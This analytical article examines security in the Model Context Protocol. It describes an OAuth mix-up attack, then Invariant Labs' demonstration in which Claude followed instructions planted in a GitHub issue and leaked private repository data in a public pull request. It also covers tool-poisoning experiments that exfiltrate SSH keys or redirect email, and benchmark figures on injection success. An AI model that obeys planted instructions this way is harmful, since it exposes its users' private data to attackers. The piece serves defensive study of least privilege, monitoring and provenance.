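The issuer checks added in July 2026 deal with mix-up attacks, in which an honest client sends an authorization code to the wrong server. DeCock describes the usual form in *Hardening OAuth in the newest 2026-07-28 MCP Release Candidate*. A user starts to log in at an authorization server that the attacker controls, and that server redirects the browser to an honest one. The user approves there, and the honest server returns a code to the client. Because the client started with the attacker's server, it sends the code there to be exchanged for a token.

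To prevent this attack, the client records the expected issuer before it opens the browser. The honest server includes its identifier with the code, and the client stops when it finds that the identifier doesn't match the recorded issuer. However, including the identifier is recommended but not required. If a server neither sends it nor advertises support for it, the client proceeds under the Model Context Protocol rules, so the attack can still work against users of that server. A future revision is expected to make the identifier compulsory. Even then, the check will protect only people whose client is honest, and in the Square attack the client belonged to the attacker.

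## The GitHub server: a valid token and a misled model

GitHub stores software projects in repositories, some public and some private. Anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, on a public one. GitHub's official MCP server lets a model read issues and files, and propose changes, in the repositories its user can access. In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs showed that an attacker could use an issue to extract private data through this server, without stealing a token or registering a client.

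### The demonstration

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test account with a public repository, which held a simple Pac-Man game, and several private ones with personal information about the owner. The researchers connected the account to Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus. The attack had four steps:

1. The attacker posted an issue on the Pac-Man repository. In the text, part of which Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, reproduces, the attacker wrote that the project's author deserved wider recognition, and asked the reader to go through the README files in all the author's repositories and add a chapter.
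2. The owner asked Claude to look at the open issues in the Pac-Man repository.
3. Claude read the attacker's issue along with the others, followed its instructions and used the server's tools to read the private repositories.
4. Claude opened a pull request, a proposed change, in the public repository. It mentioned a private project called Jupiter Star, the owner's plan to move to South America and the owner's salary, and anyone on the internet could read it.

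This is prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in material that a model reads and the model follows them. By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, so the attack works only if the owner has chosen "Always Allow" or clicks through the confirmations.

### No authorization rule was broken

If the owner ran the server locally with a stored access key, MCP's OAuth rules did not apply. But suppose it had run on the web and followed every rule in the current specification:

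- **Token and audience.** The owner had approved the token, and the client sent it to the server for which the authorization server had issued it.
- **Passthrough.** The MCP server would have used a separate token to call GitHub. That token would have had to reach the same repositories for the server to do its job.
- **Client identity.** The client was the real Claude Desktop, and the owner meant to connect it. Consent pages, redirect checks, PKCE and issuer checks all guard against an impostor or a diverted code, and there was neither.
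- **Scopes.** The token allowed its holder to read repositories and open pull requests, and Claude did nothing else.

Step-up authorization might have interrupted the attack. If the token had allowed only reading, the server would have refused the pull request and the owner would have seen a new consent page. But the page would have listed write permission without showing the text that Claude was about to publish. An owner who had let the application open a pull request the day before would not have seen the page.

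The token allowed more than the task required, since the task was only to read the issues in one public repository. But the specification does not require a server to divide its scopes by repository, so a server can conform to it and still fall well short of least privilege.

### What a token for one repository would have prevented

If the token had been limited to the Pac-Man repository, GitHub would have refused the third step, and the owner's salary would have stayed private even though Claude had followed the attacker's instructions. This defence is more dependable than one that relies on the model, because it works even if nobody recognises the issue as malicious.

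The attacker could still have misused whatever access remained. If the token allowed writing, Claude might have proposed harmful changes to the game or published private text that had reached the host by another route, such as an earlier message, a local file or a different MCP server. Some tasks, such as copying a fix from a private repository to a public one, also require the owner to grant access to both, which makes the leak possible again.

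A read-only token for all repositories would have stopped the fourth step instead. Claude would still have read the private files, and could have sent their contents out through any other tool with internet access. Willison lists three conditions for this kind of theft: access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out. The single-repository token removes access to the private data, whereas the read-only token blocks only one way to send it out.

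Invariant Labs considered fixed token permissions too rigid and proposed a rule that a monitor enforces while the application runs. The monitor checks the owner and repository named in each call and blocks any call to a second repository in the same session. The token's owner could then keep its broad permissions and work on a different project in each session. In the demonstration, reading the Pac-Man issues would have locked the session to that repository. However, the rule also stops users from copying a legitimate fix between repositories. As written, it covers only repository actions, so it would miss data from another server. Invariant was promoting its own monitoring product, but the rule is simple enough for others to implement.

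GitHub added a narrower control in August 2025, when it announced that its server would scan tool calls involving public repositories for secrets (GitHub, 2025). This makes it harder for a planted instruction to get a model to paste a credential, such as an access key, into a public repository. The scan would probably have missed the salary and the travel plans, which do not look like credentials.

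### More tools than the task needs

Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, counted more than 90 tools in GitHub's official server, including `delete_file` and `delete_workflow_run_logs` alongside harmless ones such as `get_pull_requests`. The tools' descriptions took up over 46,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes) before the user had asked for anything. Most hosts gave users no easy way to select a safe subset. Nearly all hosts enabled new tools automatically, so if a server added a tool for deleting repositories, the model could use it without anyone's approval.

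The authors all work for companies that sell security or compliance products, but other work is consistent with theirs. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 study of 177,436 tools in public MCP repositories, in which a growing share of tools took actions. They also cite research by Bühler and colleagues showing that MCP servers often run with broad access to the computer.

Removing tools from the list limits what the model can choose, but what the server can do at GitHub still depends on the token. The leak needed only the ability to read issues, read files and open a pull request, so removing every deletion tool would not have prevented it. Offering only read-only tools would have blocked the pull request. A shorter list is still worthwhile because a planted instruction can make the model call any tool it has, including destructive ones the user never meant to enable.

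### Tool poisoning

GitHub's tools did what their descriptions said, and the attacker's text arrived in their results. An attacker who runs an MCP server can instead put instructions in the tool descriptions, which the model reads before it calls any tool. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) named this attack "tool poisoning" in April, eight weeks before the GitHub demonstration.

In the first experiment, researchers connected the code editor Cursor to a server with a tool for adding two numbers. The tool's description also contained instructions for the model to read a configuration file and a private SSH key, used for logging in to other machines, and to pass their contents as an extra argument. The model did so. Cursor's confirmation dialog did not show the full arguments, so the user could approve the call without seeing the key.

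A poisoned tool does not have to run to cause harm. In another experiment, the researchers connected Cursor to a trusted email server and a malicious one. A tool description on the malicious server claimed that, for technical reasons, all email had to go to a particular address. When the user asked to email somebody else, the model used the trusted server's tool to send the message to the attacker. A log of tool calls would show only the call to the trusted tool, with the wrong recipient in its arguments.

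A server can change a tool's description after installation, so reviewing it once is not enough. Invariant called such a change a rug pull and recommended that clients pin each tool's version by storing a hash, a short fingerprint of the description, and checking it before each use. Pinning the server's software matters as well. According to Errico and colleagues, in September 2025 somebody altered an unofficial server for the email service Postmark so that it sent the attacker a blind copy of every message. The server had 1,500 weekly downloads. The model behaved correctly throughout, and no check on descriptions would have caught the change because it was in the server's code.

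### Confused deputy or prompt injection

Researchers disagree about whether the GitHub case involves a confused deputy. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the term only where the agent, the AI application carrying out the actions, has a permission that the user lacks. This matches the first two of Gallo's four conditions if the user is the person who gave the agent its task. In the paper's example, an employee who isn't allowed to open the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salaries, and the agent, which can open it, answers.

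The GitHub case fails this test because the owner of the Pac-Man repository was allowed to read the private repositories. It fits their separate definition of indirect prompt injection, in which the agent follows an instruction from an unauthenticated source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. The second condition excludes ordinary instructions, such as a website recipe that says to bake at 350°F when the user has asked the agent to follow the recipe.

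Other researchers treat whoever planted the text as the requester. Surapani and colleagues describe prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy in which untrusted content gains the user's authority. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) defines a confused deputy as an agent that an attacker manipulates through injected content, and Willison (2025) calls language models "extremely vulnerable to confused deputy attacks". Gallo's four conditions support either view, depending on who counts as the user. All four hold if the user is the attacker and posting an issue counts as sending a request. If the user is the owner, the condition that the user lacks the privilege is not met.

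Classifying the leak as a confused deputy problem suggests a different remedy from classifying it as prompt injection. Under the definition by Siu and colleagues, a confused deputy is fixed by making the agent act with the user's permissions instead of its own. GitHub's server already did that, since the token carried the owner's access, and the data still leaked. A defence against prompt injection has to establish which text led to an action and whether the action serves the user's task. Siu and colleagues describe ideal functions that would do this, but acknowledge that perfect versions may not exist. A system can avoid part of the problem by controlling where data goes. A rule against moving text from a private repository to a public one would have stopped the leak no matter who had requested the move.

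If the attacker is the requester, the natural remedy is to give each action only the authority of whoever prompted it. A stranger on GitHub may read the Pac-Man repository but not the private ones, so Claude's attempt to read the private ones on the stranger's behalf would fail. The system must then know which text prompted the call. Surapani and colleagues therefore want two records at every tool call, one of who delegated authority to whom and one of where the content came from. The second record is hard to produce because the language model reads the user's request and the attacker's issue together. *Silent Egress* (2026) notes of web pages that an agent cannot reliably tell a user's request from instructions embedded in what it fetches.

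### Tying actions to the original request

Gallo proposes comparing each action with the authority of the request that started the work, which may be much less than the user's full authority. This remedy does not depend on identifying the attacker.

An ordinary check considers the operation o and the resource r, but not the chain of events ℓ that led to the attempt. If A is the decision to allow or refuse, then A(o, r, ℓ) = A(o, r, ℓ′) for any two chains ℓ and ℓ′. The check therefore gives the same answer whether the owner asked to see a private file or the attacker's issue led Claude to open it. Gallo proves that no check of this kind can distinguish the two cases. A check that does so has to use some information about the chain.

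In Gallo's model, the original request carries a set of privileges C₀, and each later step may keep or drop privileges but never add any:

C₀ ⊇ C₁ ⊇ … ⊇ Cₙ.

Each step must also include proof that it continues the previous one. Suppose C₀ for the owner's request contains only permission to read the Pac-Man issues. Permission to read a private file is not in C₀, so it cannot be in any later set, and the system refuses the read even though the token would allow it.

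The protection is only as good as C₀. If the owner asks Claude to review all the repositories and fix what it finds, the request may legitimately include reading private files and opening pull requests. The attacker's instructions then stay within the request's limits. A person or program has to turn an ordinary sentence into a list of privileges, and the model provides no method for doing so.

A misled agent might also present an action as its own idea, which would start a new chain with the agent's full privileges. Gallo left this problem to later work, but stated in *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) that a solution must check every action and correctly attribute its cause. Attributing the cause is difficult because it again requires working out which text led the model to act.

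### How often the attacks succeed

In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (November 2026), Shaikh and Montaruli measured how often models follow poisoned tools. They tested 18 models through 12 frameworks, mostly software libraries that connect models to tools, in 45 attack scenarios, or 9,720 combinations. Each run had a harmless user task, a folder with a planted secret, an honest MCP server with tools for files and web requests, and a malicious server.

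Attacks succeeded in 2,113 (22.9%) of the 9,215 runs that produced a result. A run counted as a success if the model's software sent a tool call that contained the attacker's address or the secret, or that read a planted file, or if the attacker's test server received a request. Only 255 of the successes (12.1%) were confirmed leaks of the secret, or about 2.8% of the 9,215 runs. That figure understates the danger because in 1,067 of the other successes, the call went to a dummy tool on the malicious server that recorded it and sent nothing further. A real attacker's server could have kept whatever the call contained.

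The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of framework. Attack success rates ran from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro, while nine of the twelve frameworks fell between 23.4% and 26.1%. None of the frameworks deliberately checked tool descriptions. Pydantic AI had a lower rate, 16.6%, mainly because it rejects duplicate tool names, which happened to block 14 scenarios. In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway.

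The 0.4% figure comes from tests against known attacks. The researchers took their scenarios from published techniques, which may have been in the models' training data, and gave every model the same ones. An attacker who keeps rewriting the text for one model could do better. In addition, more than half of the scenarios put the instructions in a tool's description, so the figure is not a direct estimate for text planted in a GitHub issue.

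An earlier test, *MCPTox* (2025), reported attack success rates as high as 72.8% and found that more capable models were often easier to exploit because they followed instructions better. The newer results are mixed. In the November study, Anthropic's three newest models were all below 2%, compared with 12.5% and 14.5% for two older ones. The rate for Mistral's models rose from 21.6% for Large 2 to 43.7% for Large 3.

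Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2026) found much higher rates in *COPEX*. They kept the surrounding software fixed and ran nine models through 125 scenarios three times each, for 3,375 trials. Attacks succeeded 64.4% of the time on average, from 44.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 81.6% for Grok 4.3. Two small models with about three billion parameters resisted attacks better than five much larger ones, but not as well as the two Claude models.

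GPT-5.5 had a rate of 12.4% in the November study and 67.5% in *COPEX*. Much of that gap must come from differences between the tests, since *COPEX* covers a wider range of attacks, including some that a model cannot detect. One of these redirects the network connection, and it succeeded against every model. The *COPEX* figures therefore measure how exposed a whole system is, and only partly how well a model resists planted text.

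Scanning for suspicious text helped in both studies. Birhan and colleagues used other models to inspect the user's task, tool descriptions and tool results, which cut the mean success rate across eight types of attack by 48.8%. Their scanner read each description only once, when the tool was registered, so it would miss a rug pull. Shaikh and Montaruli's simple pattern checks on descriptions rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions.

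### Approval by habit

Shaikh and Montaruli also sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all five. LangChain, the most widely downloaded of the frameworks, replied that its library should pass on information exactly as MCP supplies it. Microsoft replied that the documentation for its AutoGen framework already describes MCP servers as trusted. The maintainers of MCP's software development kit replied to a report about rug pulls that the protection is "host-side review of tool calls".

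Under the specification, too, hosts should treat tool descriptions as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and should get the user's consent before a tool runs. The host is a sensible place for this check because it is the only component that sees all the servers and can talk to the user.

The check depends on the user's attention. Invariant Labs reported that many users already choose "Always Allow" and stop watching individual actions, although it gave no figures. Even a careful user would have had trouble spotting the GitHub attack, because reading a file and opening a pull request are routine for a programmer, and only the text of the pull request revealed the leak. Users also have a reason to stop reading approval requests if the host asks about every routine call.

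The US National Security Agency (NSA) raised the same concern in May 2026 in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, which quotes the protocol documentation's acknowledgment that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". The report warns that a server the user has already approved can often gain new capabilities or access to more data without a new request for consent. As an example, it cites a WhatsApp demonstration in which a malicious server presented a harmless description at installation and replaced it after its second use.

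The agency recommends measures that do not rely on the user noticing an attack. It advises organisations to treat every tool's output as untrusted input to the next step, run tools in sandboxes with minimal access, and log each call with its exact parameters and the identities involved. It also advises them to group tools by the sensitivity of their data, keep the groups separate, and filter outgoing connections.

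The NSA attributes the GitHub leak to blanket access, which let "malicious or compromised tools" copy private content into public repositories. It is right about access, but the tools in Invariant's demonstration were trustworthy and did what the model asked, so stricter vetting of the server would not have helped. Keeping private and public repositories in separate groups would have helped, although, as with a token for one repository, the owner could no longer have moved work between them in one session. A filter on outgoing connections would have been less useful unless it could distinguish between repositories, because the stolen data went to GitHub, where the owner's work also had to go.
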